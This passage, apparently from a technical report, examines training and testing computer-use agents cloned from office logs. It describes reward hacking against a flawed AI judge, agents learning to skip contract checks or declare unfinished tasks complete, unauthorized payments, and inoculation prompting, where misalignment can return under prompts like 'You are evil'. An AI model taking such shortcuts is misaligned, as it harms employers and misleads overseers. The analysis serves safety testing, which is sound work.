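After a few hundred updates in the first round of reinforcement learning, the agent had settled into a narrow set of actions and stopped improving. Lai and colleagues had saved its successful runs from throughout that round, and they then trained the agent to imitate a varied selection of them. Its success rate hardly changed, but it began to try different actions again, which made the second round more productive.

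The agent could call functions in the applications directly as well as click, so these scores don't measure clicking alone. In a separate test, adding such functions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 11.2 to 26.2 percent. But the agent had the same tools at every stage of training, so the improvement between stages is good evidence that practice adds something cloning doesn't.

Writing a checking program for every task is expensive, which is why Sumyk and Kosovan used the AI judge described earlier. With the judge's raw verdicts as the score, success rose from 28.3 to 41.8 percent on OSWorld, from 33.1 to 35.7 percent on a Windows benchmark and from 8.4 to 14.9 percent on a macOS one. (Their conclusion says that this slightly lowered success on OSWorld, which contradicts their own results.)

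The judge was often wrong. On Linux, the published figures imply that it passed about a quarter of failed runs and rejected about half of successful ones. Sumyk and Kosovan consider false passes the more harmful error, because they reinforce whatever the agent did in a failed run. They estimated both error rates from runs with known outcomes and replaced the judge's verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

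r̂ = (r − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

where e₋ is the share of failures that the judge passes and e₊ is the share of successes that it rejects. On average, r̂ equals the true result. Training on r̂ produced the success rates given earlier for OSWorld and macOS, 43 and 20 percent, and raised the Windows rate to 44.2 percent.

The size of this improvement is a little surprising. The formula only shifts and stretches the score, so if the error rates are constant, a policy that scores higher than another before the correction will usually still score higher afterward. The correction probably helps by making training more stable.

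### Shortcuts that a score creates or ignores

The correction also assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on what the agent does, but an agent in training will tend to find cases where they do. Suppose the judge passes 20 percent of failures and rejects 10 percent of successes. An agent that tries to file expense claims succeeds 60 percent of the time. It could instead open the confirmation page of last month's claim, which the judge would always pass even though nothing was filed.

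| | True success | Average verdict | Average corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the claim | 60% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Opens an old confirmation page | 0% | 1.00 | 1.14 |

The correction gives the right value for honest filing but values the shortcut above a perfect score. An agent would learn the shortcut from training on the flawed score, and would be unlikely to learn it from cloning because people seldom have a reason to show their managers an old confirmation page.

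Even a perfectly accurate score for completion doesn't reward checks that an agent can skip and still finish the task. Suppose an agent attempts an approval eight times and succeeds in six, but opens the contract in only two of those six. If training compares each run with the group's average of 0.75, all six successes get the same credit of 0.25, whether or not the agent opened the contract. If the extra steps occasionally cause a failure, or if the score favors shorter runs, training will gradually teach the agent to skip the check.

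Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Beyond Task Completion: Training Capable and Safe Computer-Use Agents*, which has almost the same title as Cao and colleagues' paper. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on three kinds of desktop software runs. In some, the agent completed an ordinary task. In others, it completed a task while avoiding a hazard such as a fake login page. In 81, it stopped because the request was harmful or the agent had no safe way to complete the task. They tested the agents on OSWorld and on OS-BLIND, where instructions sound harmless but lead to harm in a particular situation.

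| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary runs only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary runs and hazard avoidance | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on completed tasks made the agent more capable but hardly any safer. Most of the safety improvement came from the 81 refusals, an encouraging sign that agents can be taught to stop when they lack an approval. But when additional refusals replaced the hazard runs, the agent completed only 43.2 percent of OSWorld tasks. OS-BLIND counts an agent as avoiding harm even if it just fails at the task, so some of the avoidance may not be deliberate.

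The last row is the most relevant to skipped checks. The reinforcement learning rewarded only completion, and it barely changed how cautious the agent was after cloning. We might expect it to change carelessness just as little.

A developer who wants to change a habit therefore has to include it in the score. When selecting hazard runs for training, Kang, Yin and colleagues inspected the computer after every step, because an agent that triggers a hazard and then undoes it can leave the same final screen as one that never triggered it. Their formula for a fully safe run multiplies completion by a safety term that drops to zero at the first forbidden event. A similar score for office work could give no credit for an approval unless the agent had opened the contract, which would teach the agent to open the contract but not necessarily to read it.

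### Conditioning on quality

A developer who can't remove every bad example may be able to label them instead. This method, called conditioning on quality, trains the network to learn π(a | o, q), where q is a label such as "careful" or "careless". When the agent is in use, the developer always sets q to "careful". The agent still learns how menus and forms work from the careless examples, which filtering would have thrown away. *Maia-2* similarly conditions on chess players' ratings.

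The result can be no better than the labels. Suppose 80 percent of staff skip the contract check. If the label records whether the employee opened the contract, an agent told to be careful will open it nearly every time. If the label reflects an employee's general reputation, and employees with good reputations skip the check half the time, the agent will also skip it half the time. If the label records only whether the payment was correct, the agent will skip the check almost as often as staff do, as in the earlier fraud example. No test of this method on agents cloned from office logs appears to have been published.

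### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also adds text to the training examples, but the text is an instruction to behave in the unwanted way. To train a model on insecure code, the developer might add "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example, then leave it out when the model is used. This probably works because the instruction already accounts for the bad behavior, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

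*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way on insecure code did not show emergent misalignment under ordinary instructions. But the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write secure code" had some effect, presumably because it also mentions writing code.

Later work supports both findings. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested two behaviors in two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Prompts were more likely to bring a behavior back if they put the model in an internal state close to its state during the inoculated training. Similarity in internal state predicted the return better than similarity in wording or meaning did, so a developer can't find all the risky prompts by reading them. This correlation doesn't establish that the internal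 state causes the behavior to return.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues (2025) that inoculating instructions tend to work better if they draw out the behavior more strongly in the original model, before training. In its own experiments, the instructions often failed to draw out the behavior at all, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers generated ten rewordings of one instruction and chose the best, which told the model to play a villainous advisor.

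For an office log, the instruction might be "Approve invoices without opening the contract." Few models would refuse that, so the behavior should be easier to elicit than openly malicious behavior. But ordinary office instructions may resemble this one, so an agent that behaves well by default could start skipping checks again when a manager tells it to clear the queue before lunch.

Inoculation also doesn't teach the agent to open the contract. Without the instruction, the agent does whatever it would have done before this training, which may not include checking the contract. A developer would still need some examples of the check done properly.

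The table matches each method to the faults it is best suited to correct. Few of these methods have been tried on agents cloned from people's office work, so some of the matches are based on results from robots, games or language models.

| Method | Faults it addresses | What it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking mistakes | Copied slips, too few recoveries | A way to identify mistakes | Skipped checks, unless a written rule covers them |
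| Masking untraceable details | Made-up facts | A record of what the agent could see | No example of what to do instead |
| History dropout or leakage penalty | Repeating the last action | Only the log | Other misleading clues, and possible loss of context |
| Marking relevant features | Causal confusion | Effort from the people recorded | Causes that are not on the screen |
| DAgger | Compounding errors | An expert to label the agent's runs | The expert's own bad habits |
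| Targeted intervention | Causal confusion | Separable inputs, plus scored runs or an expert | Hidden context |
| Examples of looking up and asking | Acting without missing facts | New demonstrations and someone to ask | Unnecessary questions |
| Reinforcement learning | Compounding errors, stalling | Practice software and a score | Anything the score ignores, plus new shortcuts |
| Conditioning on quality | Shared bad practice | Labels that track the fault | Faults that the labels miss |
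| Inoculation prompting | Unwanted behavior that spreads | An instruction that elicits the behavior | Behavior that similar prompts can bring back |

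## Tests that reveal the faults of cloning

The easiest way to test a cloned agent is to measure its held-out accuracy. The developer sets some recordings aside, shows the agent each screen in them and counts how often it predicts what the person did. This test needs no working software and can't damage anything. But the test recordings come from the same people and the same recorder as the training data, so they contain the same misleading cues, gaps and habits.

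Suppose an approval takes 20 recorded actions. At one of those steps, 80 percent of staff click "Approve" at once and the rest open the contract first. Agent A always clicks "Approve" at that step, agent B always opens the contract, and they predict the other 19 actions equally well. At that step, A matches the log 80 percent of the time and B matches it 20 percent of the time, so A's overall accuracy is three percentage points higher. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the agent that skips the check. A larger test log would make the developer more confident in that choice.

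Held-out accuracy also counts harmless differences as errors. An agent that saves with Ctrl+S is marked wrong if the person used the menu. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticizes tests that compare an agent with one recorded path, because they don't account for other valid routes or the agent's ability to recover from mistakes.

### Prediction error and driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how well a model's score on recorded driving predicts how well it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car, then compared each network's steering error on recorded trips with its success rate on 25 trips of its own. Among the half of the networks with the lowest error, the correlation between error and success in a new town and new weather had a magnitude of only 0.39, so error accounted for about 15 percent (0.39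 squared) of the variation in success.

Two of the networks had similar average errors on the recordings, but one crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. The network that crashed had made a brief but large mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether the network with the lowest squared error was the best driver. They made 12 comparisons, each among two to four versions of a network. The version with the lowest error drove best in six of them, while guessing would have been right in about four.

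The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included moments after random disturbances had pushed the car off course. It reached 0.77 with images from two side cameras, which show roughly what a car would see if it had started to turn away from the road. A developer of office agents could similarly record what staff do when they take over a half-finished form that contains a mistake.

Counting errors differently also helped predict driving success in a 2018 study, but it helped less in later work. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 driving models on longer routes and scored them on collisions and traffic violations as well as distance completed. Two error measures that had correlated with success at about 0.65 in the 2018 study correlated with the new score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The studies used different scores, so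 the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Aich and colleagues improved the correlation by giving more weight to errors on frames where the model's predictions were uncertain. When they estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its predictions varied, the correlation rose to 0.69. Using several separately trained networks instead raised it to 0.80. The method is less promising for copied habits, since an agent trained on logs of thousands of people skipping a check will probably show little uncertainty when it skips the check too.

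### Prediction accuracy on phones and desktops

Researchers have since found a similar gap in agents that operate software. Five months before Meta announced its employee-tracking program, Sun, Wang and colleagues (November 2025) reported in *DigiData* on several phone agents they had built at the company by cloning human demonstrations. They compared these agents with two general-purpose models. The table shows how often each one matched a recorded step, completed a live task, and completed a live task in kinds of app absent from the DigiData training set.

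| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed | Live tasks completed, new kinds of app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.2% | 39.2% | 40.8% |
| Cloned, 1 billion parameters | 67.6% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| Cloned, 3 billion | 70.7% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| Cloned, 8 billion | 70.7% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| Cloned, 8 billion, with written reasoning | 72.8% | 47.3% | 36.7% |

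The smallest cloned agent matched the recorded steps 18 points more often than Qwen2.5-VL but completed fewer tasks, and less than half as many in new kinds of app. One likely reason is that the test demonstrations followed the same procedure as the training demonstrations, so a cloned agent scores higher for doing things the way those demonstrators did, which helps little in an unfamiliar app.

Step accuracy was still informative. Its ranking of the agents correlated at 0.72 with the ranking by human judges, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 for AI judges that assessed whole runs. These models are old, and newer ones would complete more of the tasks, but the measure would still be biased.

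*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on recorded steps explained about half of the variation in live success among six phone agents. One agent matched 56.7 percent of recorded steps but completed 13.0 percent of live tasks, while another matched 54.5 percent and completed 52.0 percent. The estimate of one half is rough because it comes from only six agents, but such a large difference in live success between two of them is hard to dismiss.

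Part of the problem is that a recorded test gives the agent the history of a person who made no mistakes. Qu and colleagues tried a compromise that adds the agent's own reasoning to the history whenever its action matches the recording. The resulting scores tracked live success more closely, but the researchers don't consider them a substitute for live tests.

Some evidence also supports recorded tests. Wang and colleagues built one from 100 of their OpenCUA desktop tasks and listed several acceptable actions for each step. Agents that scored higher on it also completed more live tasks when limited to 15 steps. The limit matters because recorded tests can't measure how well an agent recovers from errors, and 15 steps leave little time for recovery. *UItron* (2025) describes an agent that did better live than on recordings, and suggests this was because it could explore and correct itself.

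A recorded test with several accepted answers is therefore a reasonable measure of whether an agent can navigate a program, but it is much less useful for finding bad habits. Wang and colleagues removed redundant actions from their test tasks, so an agent that opens the expense policy will lose a point if a reviewer considered that step redundant.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to run the agent twice from the same situation with a single difference. This measures the effect of an intervention, like the mechanic who switches on the brake light by hand. If x and x′ are two versions of some feature and A is a behavior, the effect is

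effect = P(A | do(x)) − P(A | do(x′))

where each probability is the share of rollouts in which the agent does A. Suppose the agent clicks "Delete" in 2 of 100 rollouts when that button is gray and in 61 of 100 when it is blue. The effect of the color is 59 percentage points, and it ought to be zero.

The examples in this table are invented, but each tests for a fault that researchers have found in cloned policies or that the structure of office logs makes likely.

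| What the tester changes | What a sound agent does | What a faulty agent does | Fault exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes "Delete" blue and "Submit" gray | Still clicks "Submit" | Clicks "Delete" | Causal confusion |
| Clears the record of past actions but keeps the screen | Takes the same next action | Stops scrolling, or starts work after a long stall | Copying the last action |
| Removes or supplies a manager's approval | Pays only with the approval, and otherwise looks for it or asks | Pays equally often either way | Acting without hidden context |
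| Puts a wrong amount in the form before the agent starts | Corrects the amount | Submits the form | Poor recovery |
| Adds a rule that the contract must be opened before approval | Opens the contract | Approves at once | Copied shortcut |

Each pair needs a control, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to cloning. An agent that clicks the wrong button after a color change may cope badly with unfamiliar screens. To check this, the tester could turn both buttons green. If the agent then clicks "Submit" as usual, it can handle a new color scheme, and the blue probably misled it.

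Clearing the history is a fair test only when the screen shows everything the agent needs. It isn't fair just after the agent has pressed Ctrl+C, because the screen doesn't show what was copied. The tester can also replace the history. An agent that sees a page scrolled to the bottom should behave the same whether its history contains ten scrolls or one click on the scroll bar.

The approval test works better with four versions than with two: the approval is on the invoice, the approval is in an email that the agent can find, there is no approval, or a manager has refused it. The agent in the earlier invoice example would begin payment on half the invoices in every version. If the payment form has a box for whether a manager approved, the tester should also record what the agent enters there. Entering "Yes" in the version with no approval would be the delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

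The tester has to count questions as well as payments, or an agent could pass by asking about every invoice. *MobileWorld* (2025) scores phone agents this way. Its measure rewards agents that finish a task with few questions and penalizes those that fail to ask when they need to or ask unnecessarily.

The control for the planted mistake is the same form with the right amount. An agent that makes corrections at random would change correct amounts about as often as wrong ones. The tester should plant human slips, such as 64.20 for 46.20, and mistakes more typical of agents, such as an invented charge.

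Adding the rule about the contract tests whether approving invoices at once is a default that instructions can change or a fixed habit. Without the rule, an agent that approves at once is copying what the office does, and some managers might not mind. If it opens the contract once the rule is in its instructions, the instructions can override the habit. If it still approves at once, the developer has a more serious problem. An agent could also open the contract and ignore it, so in some runs the price in the contract should differ from the price on the invoice. An agent that approves those invoices has learned to open the contract without comparing the prices.

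Checking only the final screen would miss several of these faults, so the tester also has to record the steps that led to it. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), several small web agents had similar success rates, between 34 and 37 percent, but measuring the steps separately revealed different weaknesses. One agent was good at finding the right item but poor at finishing the task, while another explored too little. The paper also measured how much of the relevant information each agent had seen before it acted. In the contract test, the same measure would show whether the contract price had ever been on the agent's screen.

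Paired tests need a starting point that the tester can restore exactly. Standard Intelligence does this for FDM-1 by copying a virtual machine from a saved state. Business software that runs on someone else's servers is harder to reset. In SCUBA, the Salesforce test set, Dai and colleagues prepare the records for each task and afterward restore the settings they expect the task to change. This is practical for measuring success, but in a safety test an agent might change something nobody expected, and that change could still be there when the next run begins.

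### The copycat benchmark for driving planners

Self-driving researchers have run one kind of paired test on a large scale. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* uses Waymo's recordings of real traffic. A car's route in these recordings is usually easy to guess from its earlier motion, so a planner can score well just by continuing that motion.

To break this link, the researchers kept one second of recorded driving and changed the destination. They searched the road map for new routes in which the car changes lane, turns left, turns right or goes straight. They excluded unrealistic routes, such as those that change two lanes at once, and placed each new destination as far from the start as the original. This turned 3,888 recorded scenes into about 9,100 tests. A car succeeds if it gets within two meters of the destination.

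| Planner | Original: arrived | Original: crashed or left road | Varied: arrived | Varied: crashed or left road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.0% | 16.3% | 30.8% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.4% | 89.9% | 4.1% | 89.1% |
| Both | 58.0% | 41.5% | 49.6% | 49.1% |

When the destination was varied, the imitation-only planner's arrival rate fell by 20 points and the combined planner's by about 8. The combined planner seems less dependent on the recorded route, but arrival rates alone don't show how safely each planner drove. The combined planner crashed or left the road in about half of the varied tests, twice as often as the imitation-only planner.

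The drop for the imitation-only planner is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. That planner forecasts several likely paths from the recent traffic and the map, but does not receive the destination as an input. In the varied tests, the researchers had it follow whichever forecast ended nearest the destination. When it followed its most probable forecast, as it did in the original tests, it arrived only about 21 percent of the time. The benchmark also counts a car as "stuck" if it does not arrive, crash or leave the road, so a car that drove safely along the original route would be classed with one that never moved.

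A desktop version would start with the same few screens and actions and then vary the instruction. Suppose someone in the log opens the expense program and clicks "New expense". The agent then takes over with an instruction to file the taxi fare, check on last month's claim or delete an old draft. An agent that files a fare regardless of the instruction is continuing the recording.

The Waymo tests would need several changes for use in an office. The agent must receive the instruction for the new task, or its failure would not be evidence about copying. Nobody drove Waymo's new routes, so it is hard to say how many of them a good driver would have completed. In an office, a person could do each new task first to confirm that it is possible and count the actions it takes. The tester should also record whether a failed agent did the original task, repeated itself, stopped or did damage, because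 each suggests a different fault.

### Comparing agents with people

Another way to study a cloned agent is to measure how closely its work resembles that of people. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people on 30 desktop tasks. Eight sighted people did the tasks, as did eight blind people using a screen reader (software that speaks the contents of the screen). One agent worked in the ordinary way and another through a screen reader. Neither was cloned from these participants, so the study shows how to measure resemblance but not what cloning produces.

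The researchers labeled each recording at four levels, from lowest to highest: the input itself, such as a click or key press; the action's effect on the interface; the method it belongs to, such as editing or searching; and the goal it serves. They then compared how often each label and short sequence of labels occurred in two recordings, scoring the match on a scale where 100 means identical proportions.

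| Pair | Inputs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two sighted people | 86.2 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary agent and a sighted person | 42.8 | 73.5 |
| Two blind people | 93.8 | 71.4 |
| Screen-reader agent and a blind person | 88.7 | 70.7 |

The ordinary agent's inputs were very different from those of sighted people, but its methods were nearly as similar to theirs as sighted people's methods were to each other's. Comparing only clicks or only methods would therefore give a misleading picture of how much the agent works like a person.

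The study also reports that the agents pursued a smaller range of goals than people did. The ordinary agent's recordings contained 45 distinct goals, compared with 86 for the sighted people. The screen-reader agent's recordings contained 35, compared with 88 for the blind people. The agents often left out side goals such as looking for help or closing extra windows.

However, these totals compare one agent with eight people, who together will produce more variety even if each is no more varied than the agent. With one recording per task, the ordinary agent's 45 distinct goals over 30 tasks come to at least 1.5 goals per task. That is about the average for people, so the ordinary agent may not have a narrower range than a typical person. The screen-reader agent averaged only 1.17, which looks like a real difference. A fairer comparison would count each person's goals separately or run eight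 different agents.

An agent's resemblance to people does not measure the quality of its work. Blind participants averaged 9.7 actions each time they navigated to something, compared with 1.3 for sighted participants, but neither group was working incorrectly. The ordinary agent verified its work more often than sighted people did, which lowers its resemblance to them but is probably an improvement. An agent cloned perfectly from an office where most people skip the contract would get an excellent score for resemblance, even though it would usually skip the contract too.

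When agents are weak, the better ones can still be the ones that most resemble people. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), phone agents that completed more tasks also tended to take fewer excess actions. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 50 percent of tasks and ran out of steps in 33 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 23 percent and ran out in 221. An agent that wanders until it runs out of steps doesn't behave like a person, so becoming more competent makes it look more human. Once an agent can do the job, it could come to resemble people more by improving its judgment or by copying their faults more closely.

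### Safety tests

Paired tests check for faults that the tester already suspects. Broader safety tests can reveal others by recording any harm an agent does during ordinary tasks. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone, counts three problems separately from success: declaring an unfinished task complete, changing something the agent had no reason to change, and continuing after reaching the goal. The last is likely in agents cloned from recordings that don't mark when a task is complete.

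When Sun and colleagues tested their phone agents on real apps, human operators watched and stopped any run in which the agent was about to do something unsafe. They stopped about 0.5 percent of runs, nearly always because the agent was enabling a permission that the user had not granted. A clone might learn this from people, who often tap "Allow" without reading. But the researchers didn't compare how often the cloned agents and the others were stopped, and 0.5 percent of 309 tasks is only one or two runs per agent.

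An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. Dai and colleagues found that open-source agents with strong results on OSWorld completed less than 5 percent of the study's Salesforce tasks. An agent that can't find the payment page won't make an unauthorized payment, and a safety test such as OS-BLIND would count that as harm avoided. A tester could pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that requires the same clicks, and count avoided harm as caution only if the agent completed the harmless task.

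### Tracing a fault to cloning

None of these tests shows where a fault came from. An agent that approves invoices without reading them may have learned this from the log, but its language model may already have had the tendency, or reinforcement learning may have added it later. A developer can distinguish these causes by saving the model at each stage of training and giving every version the same tests.

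The figures below are invented. Each version starts 200 runs on the approval page, with the contract one click away.

| Version | Approves without opening the contract |
|---|---|
| Before training on the log | 15% |
| Cloned from the office log | 72% |
| Cloned from an equal number of recordings in which staff opened the contract | 12% |
| Cloned from the office log, then reinforcement learning | 88% |

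Cloning raised the model's rate of skipping the contract by 57 points. If the model had already skipped it 70 percent of the time before training on the log, cloning would have contributed little to the fault. The careful recordings serve as a control, showing that the increase came from the skipped checks in the log rather than from training on office recordings in general. Reinforcement learning then added 16 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 8 points.

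Starting every run on the approval page matters because the untrained model may be unable to get there by itself. It would then never skip a check, and cloning would seem to have created a fault when it had only taught the model to reach the page where the fault appears. A fifth version, trained with reinforcement learning but no cloning, would show whether the model can learn the shortcut from the score alone.

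The names of training stages can also mislead. Qu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same phone recordings, once by ordinary cloning and once by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did somewhat better on familiar apps and much better on unfamiliar ones. But it rewarded the agent for matching the recorded action, so the agent never practiced in a live app, and copying a bad habit from the recordings would have earned full reward. The starting model was also already a specialized phone and computer agent. To find out what an agent learned from a log, a developer has to start with a version from before any similar training, which outsiders often can't obtain.

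Lai and colleagues measured task success stage by stage, and a developer could measure faults the same way. No one appears to have published such a comparison for an agent cloned from office logs.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs without once making an unauthorized payment. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

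(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The agent could therefore still fail about 1 percent of the time, making roughly 100 unauthorized payments in 10,000 tasks. After n runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, so lowering the bound to one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs.

Copied virtual machines make many runs practical, but the runs also have to be independent. If a tester runs 30 invoices ten times each and the agent always does the same thing with a given invoice, the 300 runs provide only 30 independent observations. If none of them fails, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 9.5 percent.

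A test can also miss a fault if the dangerous situation is rare. Suppose one invoice in 100 lacks an approval and the agent pays every unapproved invoice. A test of 300 randomly chosen invoices has about a 5 percent chance of including no unapproved ones, and the agent would then pass.

The tester can do much better by using 300 different unapproved invoices. If the agent pays none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for unapproved invoices is about 1 percent. Since only one invoice in 100 is unapproved, the upper bound across all invoices is about one unauthorized payment in 10,000. Establishing that bound with the usual mix of invoices would take 30,000 runs without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the unapproved ones the agent will meet at work, and it covers only the kind of failure the tester thought to set up.
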